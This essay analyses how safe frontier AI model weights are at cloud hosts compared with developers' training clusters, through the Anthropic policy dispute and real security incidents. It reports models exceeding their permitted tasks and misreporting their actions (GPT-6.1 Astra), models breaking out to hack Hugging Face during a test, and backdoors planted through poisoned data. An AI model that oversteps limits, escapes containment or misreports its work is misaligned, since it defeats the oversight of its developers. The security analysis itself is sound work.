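The formula also assumes that a failure in one place does not make failure elsewhere more likely. This is false for copies within one cloud, because a cloud company normally manages many regions with the same login systems and software.

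Counting regions separately can therefore greatly overstate the risk. Twenty regions at 3% each would give a 46% chance of theft if they failed independently. If the shared login system were the only way in, the chance would still be 3%. The true figure lies between the two, because attackers could also bribe technicians or tamper with deliveries at each building.

Shared hardware has a similar effect. The commenter who defended Amazon's servers was describing the Nitro System, a shared design that is supposed to keep Amazon's own staff out of customers' data. The commenter cited a review by an outside security firm, NCC Group, that found no gaps in that claim. The design protects Amazon's copies in every region if it works, but if it has a flaw, the same attack may work in all of them.

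The training cluster may not be independent of the marketplace either. When a hyperscaler builds a cluster for a developer, some of the same technicians may maintain both, and the same administrator accounts may have access to both. Jang noted that Anthropic trains and serves on hardware from the same suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's chips could expose weights in both places. Other overlap varies by site, and is smaller when the developer employs its own administrators than when it rents a fully managed cluster.

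Suppose that 2 percentage points of the cluster's 5% risk and of one host's 3% risk come from the theft of the same administrator account. The total before hardening is then 11.5% instead of 13.3%, because the formula counted one break-in twice. If the developer reduces the cluster's other risks to 0.5% but leaves the account alone, the total falls to 9.2%, a drop of 2.3 points instead of 4.1. The cluster still has a 2.5% chance of losing its weights, and that risk also applies to models the developer has never sent to a cloud. Separating the two sets of accounts may therefore help more than adding another physical barrier.

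### What the limit means for the cluster

Habryka's limit holds whether or not the places fail independently. The chance that someone steals the weights somewhere is at least the chance at the most exposed place and at most the sum of the chances at all of them. With three hosts at 3% each and a cluster at 0.5%, the total is between 3% and 9.5%, and spending more on the cluster can't bring it below 3%.

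Hardening the cluster still helps protect a model that is already on the clouds if a thief would otherwise have got the weights from the cluster and no one would have got them from a host. For example, a dishonest researcher at the developer may be able to reach the cluster's storage but cannot log in to Amazon's deployment accounts. Malicious code in a tool that only the training team uses is another such threat. But if attackers find a flaw in chips that the cluster and the hosts share, better guards and stricter logins at the cluster will do little to protect a model that is also in the cloud.

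The argument also leaves open which place is least secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A hyperscaler with decades of experience may well do better. If so, the developer's own cluster sets the limit, and improving it is probably the best use of money until it is as secure as the hosts.

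Beyond that point, there is more to gain from improving the hosts. In the invented example with hosts at 3%, lowering all three to 0.5% cuts the total from 13.3% to 6.4%, compared with 9.2% for hardening the cluster alone. Doing both cuts it to 2.0%. RAND's design for secure inference data centres is meant to reduce the hosts' share through strict partitions, one-way network links, and mathematical checks on the system's design. A developer that sells through three clouds would need all three to make changes on this scale. If only one went from 3% to 0.5% and the cluster stayed at 5%, the total would still be 11.1%.

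## The view that cloud partners can be trusted with the weights

Anthropic disputes that its cloud hosts are a weak point. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, told Habryka the company applies the same security standard on cloud platforms as everywhere else. Holden Karnofsky said the standard does not cover theft ordered by a host's executives, and that he doubted they would want to try it.

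### The case for trusting the hosts

The standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's own set of safeguards, which is different from RAND's SL3. Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed under it. ASL-3 covers both misuse by customers and theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the security measures are meant to stop people from illicitly obtaining the weights.

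Clinton wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exception for any of the clouds Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have broken the company's policy. He also said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships, so outsiders have his assurance but no description of what Amazon, Google or Microsoft does to protect the weights.

Anthropic (2026) still publishes its non-binding October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 security measures. Access to the weights would be temporary and require approval from several people. Security staff would collect logs in one place and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic can do all of this on machines it operates. On Bedrock, its engineers cannot log in to the accounts that hold Claude, so Amazon has to run these measures or equivalents. Clinton's assurance is therefore partly about Amazon's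 work, which Anthropic can vet but can't watch directly.

Karnofsky started from the harm that a theft would cause. At the capability level of late 2025, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups. He thought Anthropic needed to keep out most opportunistic attackers to contain that threat. He did not think theft by a cloud company would add much to the risk, though he said it could once models became more capable.

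This argument is reasonable for the kind of theft Habryka described. A cloud executive who stole Claude to improve a rival product would have good reason to keep the copy secret, and the theft would bring no terrorist closer to having it. The copy could leak later, since it wouldn't be covered by the normal security procedures. But a leak would require a second failure, and a terrorist group might find it easier to trick the public version of the model into helping.

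Karnofsky also doubted that the cloud companies have a motive to steal the weights. He didn't think they have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable than it was then. He added that a company has its own reasons to limit and vet the people with access. Amazon would lose customers well beyond AI if one of its administrators sold Claude's weights, so it has reason to prevent this whatever Anthropic's contract requires.

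Dave Kasten, another participant in these discussions, asked which of the cloud partners' protections an attacker would get through, and why it mattered that the weights were at another company. He said he was "extremely willing" to believe that the protections fell short. But as he understood it, the weights run inside a locked-down, hardware-protected environment that receives keys only when it needs them, in buildings already designed to limit what a dishonest employee can do. The same companies run clouds for the US government's top-secret data, so he presumed that they are among the best in the world at stopping insiders.

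Habryka answered that an Amazon executive could tamper with a server's hardware in person, or read the weights as they pass between the memory and the processor. Whether that would work depends on hardware isolation, which a later section covers. He also thought that Amazon's skill with top-secret clouds might not carry over to the ordinary data centres that run Claude. Kasten's question is still a fair one to ask anyone who says that hosts are weak in general, because a bribed technician, a stolen administrator password and a tampered server call for different defences, and a host may be good at some of these and bad at others.

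### The wording in dispute

Habryka's complaint was about a promise. He said he didn't particularly care how Anthropic secured its weights as long as its policy meant something. In version 2.2, the May 2025 policy then in force, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

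Anthropic's security commitment excludes states that target it specifically and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. Amazon and Google might be counted among those ten, but Habryka objected that their staff could reach the companies' own machines without a new attack, and that if companies like these counted, there would be far more than ten.

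A footnote to "internal employees" excluded another group, "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Until 14 May 2025, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also said that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk.

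A clause in the same version required Anthropic to document how every relevant model would meet the security criteria, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This supports Clinton, because it applies the standard to weights held in the cloud. It doesn't settle whether the standard has to stop the partner's own staff, since a host could meet it against outside hackers and still be unable to stop its own executives.

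### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage teams covers one at Microsoft if a cloud host's staff count as outsiders. The May 2025 footnote excludes them from that promise if they count as insiders with access to the machines. Clinton told Habryka privately that the footnote dealt with his concerns.

Habryka thought that "insiders" clearly meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. He had asked five to fifteen people, many with some security background, and found nobody outside Anthropic who read it the other way. The text gives his reading some support, since the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and the changelog justifies the exclusion by the small number of employees. A participant in the discussion searched RAND's report on securing weights and found that it almost always discusses insider threats in terms of employees,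 although one passage gives employees only as an example.

Karnofsky said the broader meaning of "insider" seemed natural to him and cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources. The agency's examples include vendors and repair staff, so a Microsoft technician who services Anthropic's machines could well be an insider under that definition.

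Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. If each person had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting a thief use their access, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and most people at a host would have a much lower chance than an engineer who works on the model. But an exclusion that looks harmless for a few dozen vetted employees is harder to justify for thousands of people whom Anthropic has never met.

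Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners were authorised. He was counting people with permission to access the weights, whereas the footnote refers to access to systems that process them. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

He clarified that he considered partners' employees in scope if they can touch the machines but have no permission to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

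The table shows whom Anthropic would have promised to stop under each reading of the footnote.

| Person who tries to steal the weights | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders (Habryka) | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider | Only people with permission to access the weights count as sophisticated insiders (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with permission to access the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
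| Host's engineer with permission to access the weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Host's technician who can only touch the machines | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Host's executive with no such permission | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

Karnofsky's clarification brought him closer to Habryka than his first reply had suggested. If an executive has no permission to access the weights, the promise seems to cover the theft that Karnofsky had called out of scope. Their remaining disagreement was about how hard it would be for such people to get the weights out. Karnofsky thought it would be quite difficult, though he wasn't confident, and Habryka thought it would be fairly easy. By the end of the exchange, Habryka had lowered his estimate of how many people had both motive and opportunity to hundreds, or perhaps only tens.

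Habryka and Karnofsky also agreed about priorities more than their argument suggests. Habryka thought it was fine for Anthropic not to defend against its largest American competitors yet, but he wanted Anthropic to state this in its policy. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he suggested making an explicit exception for major computing providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

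### What the policies promise in late 2026

The next version, a complete rewrite led by Karnofsky, came out in February 2026. Anthropic removed the list of attackers and the footnote rather than defining "insider", and also removed the clause on third-party environments.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It also expects, but does not guarantee, that it can make a strong argument that weight theft will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would fail if a small group could easily steal Claude's weights from an Amazon data centre, so the policy still covers the hosts indirectly. But the policy no longer commits Anthropic to documenting how each partner's environment meets the standard,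 and the list that would show whether corporate espionage teams are covered is in a superseded version.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry secure more dangerous models roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund judged that this weakened the company's future security commitments while leaving existing protections in place. Clinton had written to Habryka that "eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+", apparently meaning either that Anthropic would extend the next level of protection to the clouds or that it would treat clouds differently at that level. Anthropic has since stopped defining an ASL-4 standard, so its policy now contains no commitment matching either meaning.

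For AI that could automate top-level research, Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models but also develop competing ones, so by Anthropic's reasoning they could become threats at that level of capability if no such regime exists. This fits Karnofsky's remark that his view of partners might change as AI improves.

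Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but the policy allows it to redact details about the organisations it works with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses weight security alongside sandboxes and code review, as a way to block harm by models used inside the company. A dishonest technician at a host is a different danger. A safety officer at Anthropic must review major deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report. But Williams and Freund concluded that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

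OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its security requirements on how dangerous a model is. The April 2025 version requires a matching standard of security for models rated High, and describes that standard through general practices such as layered defences, limited access and independent audits. These could apply to a cloud host, but OpenAI did not set out how a host should prove that it follows them. OpenAI had also not yet written a security standard for models rated Critical. It presumably settled on one before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model that Amazon and Microsoft both host, but customers can't tell from the 2025 text what OpenAI required of those hosts.

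The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help with certain weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Because Google hosts Gemini itself, its technicians are insiders by any definition, and it can set one standard for the training site and the cloud without negotiating with anyone. It still has to deal with dishonest employees, one of whom has already caused it trouble.

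### A stolen key and a test account at Microsoft

Habryka guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's. The best public evidence on this is a break-in that began in May 2023, when hackers linked to China started reading email in Microsoft's cloud. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

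The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft used to confirm that people had logged in. They could use it to forge proof of identity for other people's accounts. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open business and government mailboxes too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key but could not establish which was right.

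The stolen key gave access to mailboxes, and nothing in the Board's report suggests that it could have given access to a machine running an AI model. But a similar theft could expose a model's weights. Machines that serve a model usually have to prove their identity to another system before they receive the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who could forge that proof might receive the decryption key, and would then need only the encrypted files.

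The way the theft was discovered is also a bad sign for developers. The State Department noticed it in detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. A developer whose model runs in one of Bedrock's deployment accounts has no such logs, so it could not have noticed and reported a similar theft.

The Board found that other large cloud companies used protections Microsoft lacked, such as automatic replacement of signing keys. Microsoft had replaced this kind of key manually, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to an outage. The Board's finding supports Habryka's ranking, at least for 2023. Microsoft says it has since moved the signing system to hardware-isolated machines and made security part of every employee's performance review.

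Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service entered Microsoft a few months later, in November 2023. By Microsoft's account, they tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into one that belonged to an old test system and did not require a second proof of identity. They then used an old test application with excessive permissions to get into the company's corporate email, where they read messages of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft noticed the intrusion in January 2024. By March it had found that the hackers were using secrets from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems, though it had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

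This route comes closer to one that could lead to the weights. Engineers at a developer and its host have to exchange technical details to get a model running, and they sometimes put passwords in their messages. Source code for the software that serves models would show an attacker where the weights are and which checks protect them. The hackers would still have had to get from the corporate network to the production machines and move a very large file out unnoticed. No public evidence shows that they could have done this.

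The Russian case also bears on Anthropic's old promise. Guessing common passwords is a well-known attack, and version 2.2 covered states that used broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic's weights. Yet the same group might start with a method that the promise covered and only later discover that it had reached something valuable.

### Engineers in China, and an engineer at Google

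In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified military data. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they gave instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who entered the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days, and the Defense Department ordered an outside audit. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the arrangement.

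A similar arrangement for the machines that serve a model could expose its weights. A malicious command could copy decrypted weights from memory or turn off a limit on outgoing data, and the person entering it might mistake it for routine maintenance. Counting authorised people, as Karnofsky did, would include the escorts but miss the engineers in China, who decided what the machines would do without having permission themselves. The Defense Department was surprised to learn who maintained its systems, and a smaller customer such as an AI developer might be too.

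Google's case is the only one here in which the thief targeted AI technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors said he got material past the company's controls by pasting it into a notes application on his work laptop, converting it to PDF files and uploading those. Meanwhile, he built ties with Chinese technology companies and founded one of his own. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

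Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the charges, he did not take weights, and his method of pasting material into a notes application would hardly have worked for terabytes of data. An engineer with permission to copy weights would have needed another way to get them out, which limits on outgoing data are meant to block. But Google is widely regarded as one of the best-defended companies, and it discovered the main uploads only at the end of 2023, well over a year after they began. A host might not notice a patient employee any sooner.

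A partner can also fail to follow a developer's security instructions without intending harm. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during security tests because an outside testing partner left internet access on, although Anthropic had told it to turn access off. Some of the sessions lasted more than a day. The partner was not a cloud host and no weights leaked, but a promise that every environment meets the same standard depends on partners doing what they agreed to do.

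### No confirmed theft from a hyperscaler

As of December 2026, no developer or hyperscaler had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's unpublished weights from Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. This is evidence for Clinton and Karnofsky's view, since the three companies have hosted valuable models for several years and many groups want them.

The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against theft by criminals than by spies. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, which would make the theft more likely to become public. A state intelligence service or a rival company would keep quiet, and the victim might never find out. Less official information has also been available since January 2025, when the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. No comparable public investigation of a hyperscaler has appeared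 since.

Both leaks that RAND counted began with copies that a developer had given to someone else, though neither came from a hyperscaler. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. These recipients had the files themselves and far weaker controls than Amazon has. Still, the leaks show that one person at a partner can leak a model even when the organisation has no intention of stealing it.

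Press reports of stolen access to AI are usually about customer accounts, not weights. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole customers' cloud passwords and ran up bills on models such as Claude. Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from customers of its OpenAI service to generate harmful images. In both cases the intruders could send requests to the model until someone shut off the account. They never had the weights, and the model kept running on the host's machines with whatever safeguards the host and developer had built around it.

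### Would another host be safer?

A developer worried by Microsoft's security record could do more of the serving itself or move to a smaller cloud company. Public evidence gives no strong reason to expect better security from either.

AI developers are young companies that have grown very quickly. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from discussions about its technology, the New York Times reported more than a year later. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, in a public software package.

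Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (December 2026) that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was typical of what AI tools were now finding across the industry. If so, Amazon, Microsoft and Google probably have many such issues too, and far more people to fix them. Anthropic was also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, but the company evidently thought its own protections needed work before it trained a more capable model.

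Smaller hosts have had security problems that came closer to exposing models. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, which stores and runs models for others, and found a way to reach other customers' data. They found a similar weakness at Replicate, which runs models for paying users, that could have exposed customers' private models. Both companies fixed the flaws, and no theft is known in either case. Hugging Face had a more serious break-in in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked it during a test.

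In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of many customers of Snowflake, which may host Astra. About 165 customers received warnings that they might be affected. The security company Mandiant investigated and found no sign that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Most of the customers affected had not required a second proof of identity, and Snowflake had not made them do so.

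These records are hard to compare fairly. Microsoft runs far more systems than Replicate, attracts more capable attackers and has had a government board examine its failures in public. A small host may have a clean record only because no one has looked for failures. The known cases do suggest that hyperscalers are better placed than most alternatives to stop criminals and opportunists, the attackers Karnofsky cared about most. But Microsoft has twice failed to keep out state hackers, who began by exploiting fairly simple mistakes it had made. A developer that left Microsoft for that reason would be more secure only if its new host could stop the same hackers, and smaller cloud companies have published very little that would show whether they can.

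## The view that the cluster protects what is never served

Choosing a better host protects the models that customers can already use. It doesn't protect a developer's next model, or the half-trained versions, code and research behind it, because no marketplace has them. People who want to spend heavily on securing the training cluster mostly want to protect these assets.

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, made this case in March 2026 in a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group argues that when a developer is close to fully automating its own AI research, a model's economic value comes "increasingly from conducting internal automated R&D" and speeding up science, more than from serving customers. If so, a spy who copies a model from Bedrock gets the less valuable part of what the developer owns.

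The group plans for attacks by the top-priority state operations in RAND's OC5 category, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything published. Besides the weights, it wants to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, training material that an attacker could corrupt, and model outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation. It also treats AI models as possible insiders, since a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but the first draft has no defences specific to that threat. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

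The group thanks Jason Clinton, who defended Anthropic's cloud hosts to Habryka, for contributing, though it says that contributors don't necessarily agree with the whole draft. The two positions are compatible, because someone can trust Amazon with a model that is on sale and still want much stronger protection for one that isn't.

The claim about value is a forecast, and developers had not clearly reached that stage in 2026. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview widely in research and model training, according to company documents quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. But Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that other models played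 a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Models at both companies already do some of the work of building their successors, though people still direct it.

### What stays with the developer

Every checkpoint from a training run is a portable copy of the model, and existing security standards don't protect it well enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

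A full training checkpoint is much larger than the copy a host receives. It contains the weights, usually at higher precision, and running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. A model that takes one terabyte to serve can need a checkpoint of ten or more. The extra size makes a checkpoint slower to steal, though a thief who only wants to run the model can take just the weights. With the full checkpoint, a thief can resume training where the developer stopped.

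A dedicated cluster is also hard to monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the usual ways of inspecting network traffic may not keep up with the amount of data the chips exchange, and that an intruder who reaches the systems that manage the machines could spread across the cluster. Stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time, so security staff may hesitate to do it. The analysis covers clusters with a single owner and user, which should be the easiest kind to defend.

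Developers also keep versions of a model from before its safety training, which would save a thief the work of undoing that training. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief who stole the public version could still undo the safety training, so keeping the earlier version secret probably delays a competent thief by much less than keeping the whole model secret does.

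The difference between a restricted model and a public one can be small. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Only verified organisations can use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through all three clouds. If the safeguards are mostly filters around the model, a thief who stole Fable 5.2 from Amazon would effectively have Mythos 5.2 too.

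A host does not need the code and data used to train a model. It receives the finished weights and the software to run them, and neither contains the failed experiments, the training schedule or the rules for choosing data. Someone who stole the model from a host could work out some of this from its structure but would still be far from able to train the next model.

An unreleased model may still leave the training cluster. When staff use it for coding or research, inference may run in another building, on a hyperscaler's machines. Hardening the cluster protects only the copies kept there, and copies on ordinary cloud machines face much the same risks as copies of models sold through the marketplaces.

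### How long models stayed unreleased in 2026

The table shows five models that Anthropic or OpenAI used internally before release, or never released. For the OpenAI models, the first date is when public evidence first shows the model in use, so the actual gaps are longer.

| Model | Known internal use in 2026 | Release | Known time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February | Announced 7 April, with some partners using it earlier | 42 days to the announcement |
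| Unnamed OpenAI model | Before September | None; OpenAI deactivated it | Never released |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August | 3 September | At least 33 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September | None by 6 October | At least 35 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release | Never released |

Anthropic did not keep Mythos Preview to itself for the full six weeks. Many of its launch partners, a group that included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic may have had sole access for only two or three weeks. This doesn't show that the weights left Anthropic's systems early, because partners can use a model through an API without holding its weights.

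An internal version of Astra solved or advanced ten mathematical problems that had each been open for at least a decade. OpenAI published the results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, so that version must have existed for some time before then.

OpenAI already had a better model when it released Astra. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set an unreleased model to work on several famous mathematical problems on 1 September, and four days later the model's agents had an answer to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI described a "step change in performance". A thief who broke into Azure that week would have stolen a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, at least in mathematics.

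By 6 October OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts produced by the unreleased model, covering hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This is good evidence that a model can be valuable before anyone can buy it, but weaker evidence for the Task Force's claim about automated AI research, since a model that can prove theorems may not be good at designing training runs. If the model later became GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale on 17 November, the gap was at least eleven weeks.

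OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the model because, in internal tests, it sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model for later members of the GPT-6 family, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. A base model is the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, before the developer shapes its behaviour. Anyone who stole GPT-6.1 would therefore also have much of the work behind its successors, and a model with the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve it.

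The fifth model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI never named it publicly and has since deactivated it. A deactivated model can still exist as files, and a developer has good reasons to keep them, such as studying what went wrong. No host ever received this model, so it can only be stolen from OpenAI's own storage.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including stronger encryption and protection of the weights. Customers could not use Astra yet, so the pause affected only OpenAI's own work.

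Some work stayed paused longer than the rest. Eleven days later, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Separately, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covered.

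OpenAI evidently thinks that unreleased models need strong protection, but its main concern was escape rather than theft. The Hugging Face attack had shown that models running in OpenAI's research systems could break out and get into another company's systems. Much of the new security contains the models by isolating the programs they write and limiting their internet access. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions encryption of Astra's checkpoints and tighter rules on who can access them, which would directly hinder a thief.

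The episode suggests that training clusters are not always sealed off. Modern training often involves letting a model run code and use online tools, and OpenAI's research clusters allowed both before the attack. An intruder could get in through the same connections. OpenAI says that it has since designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or service is not enough to reach the internet or its other internal networks. An unreleased model was probably easier to steal before those changes than a few weeks later.

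### How a stolen model loses value

The value of a stolen model falls as free alternatives catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best models with freely downloadable weights trail the best closed models by about four months on average. A thief who stole a typical closed model on its release day would have about four months before anyone could download something comparable, while one who stole it three months later would have only about one month.

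Stealing a model from its developer gives a thief a longer lead than waiting for the release. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when it announced the model. If the average held, someone who stole it on the first day would have had it for about five and a half months before a free equivalent appeared, over a third longer than someone who waited for the release.

The average also suggests that hosts spend much of their effort guarding old models. If an open model matches GPT-6 Astra in January 2027, Amazon will still have to guard Astra's weights until at least September, even though many thieves could download the open model instead. OpenAI's newest model would by then be worth far more to steal.

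The four-month figure is an average across overall capability, and a model's most dangerous skills may not follow it. An open model could match Astra at writing and ordinary programming but be much worse at breaking into well-protected systems, because its developer left that skill out on purpose or lacked the specialised training data. The stolen copy of Astra would then stay valuable to a hacker long after it had lost most of its value to a company that wanted a free chatbot.

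Even where the lag is four months, a model like Astra could do a lot of damage in that time. During one OpenAI test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting the flaws to V8's maintainers. Criminals with a stolen copy could look for other flaws and use them before anyone fixed them. An equally capable open model released later would not undo those attacks, and would bring new dangers.

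### Tampering during training

An intruder may want to change a model instead of copying it. The Task Force lists integrity as a goal alongside secrecy. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model or its training without permission. An intruder could, for example, plant a backdoor that makes the model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then write insecure code. They could do this by adding examples to the training data, editing the training software or altering a checkpoint.

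Every host then receives the altered weights, and the developer may also use them for its own coding and research. If the developer reuses the base model for its next model, as OpenAI planned to do with the base model of GPT-6.1, a backdoor planted early enough could carry over. A model with a backdoor could also influence any model whose training it supervises.

An intruder at a single host can affect only that host's customers. To recover, the operator can delete the altered copy and load a clean one from the developer, perhaps within hours. On Bedrock the developer can't inspect the copy directly, although it could send the same test questions to several clouds and look for unexpected differences. That would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. Recovering from tampering in the cluster is much harder, because the developer has to work out when the change happened and retrain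 from an earlier checkpoint it trusts.

Extra hosts raise the total risk of theft because a thief needs only one copy. They don't raise a given customer's risk of using an altered model, which depends only on the cluster and that customer's own host. If the yearly chance of successful tampering is *c* at the cluster and *h* at the host, and the two are independent, the customer's risk is:

P(altered model) = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − h)

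If the risk is 5% at the cluster and 3% at the host (both figures are invented), the customer's combined risk is 7.9%. Hardening the cluster to 0.5% cuts that by more than half, to 3.5%. In the earlier example with three hosts, the same improvement reduced the risk of theft by less than a third. Hardening the cluster also helps every customer, whereas better security at Amazon would help only Amazon's customers.

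Even a hardened cluster doesn't stop every kind of tampering, because most training data comes from outside, including the public web. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were far smaller than today's best. But an attacker could post such documents online without any access to the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but they admit that no known method reliably detects what a sophisticated attacker might hide in it.

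### Research methods are harder to contain

A developer's methods may be worth more than any one of its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power, and could use the methods again for its next model.

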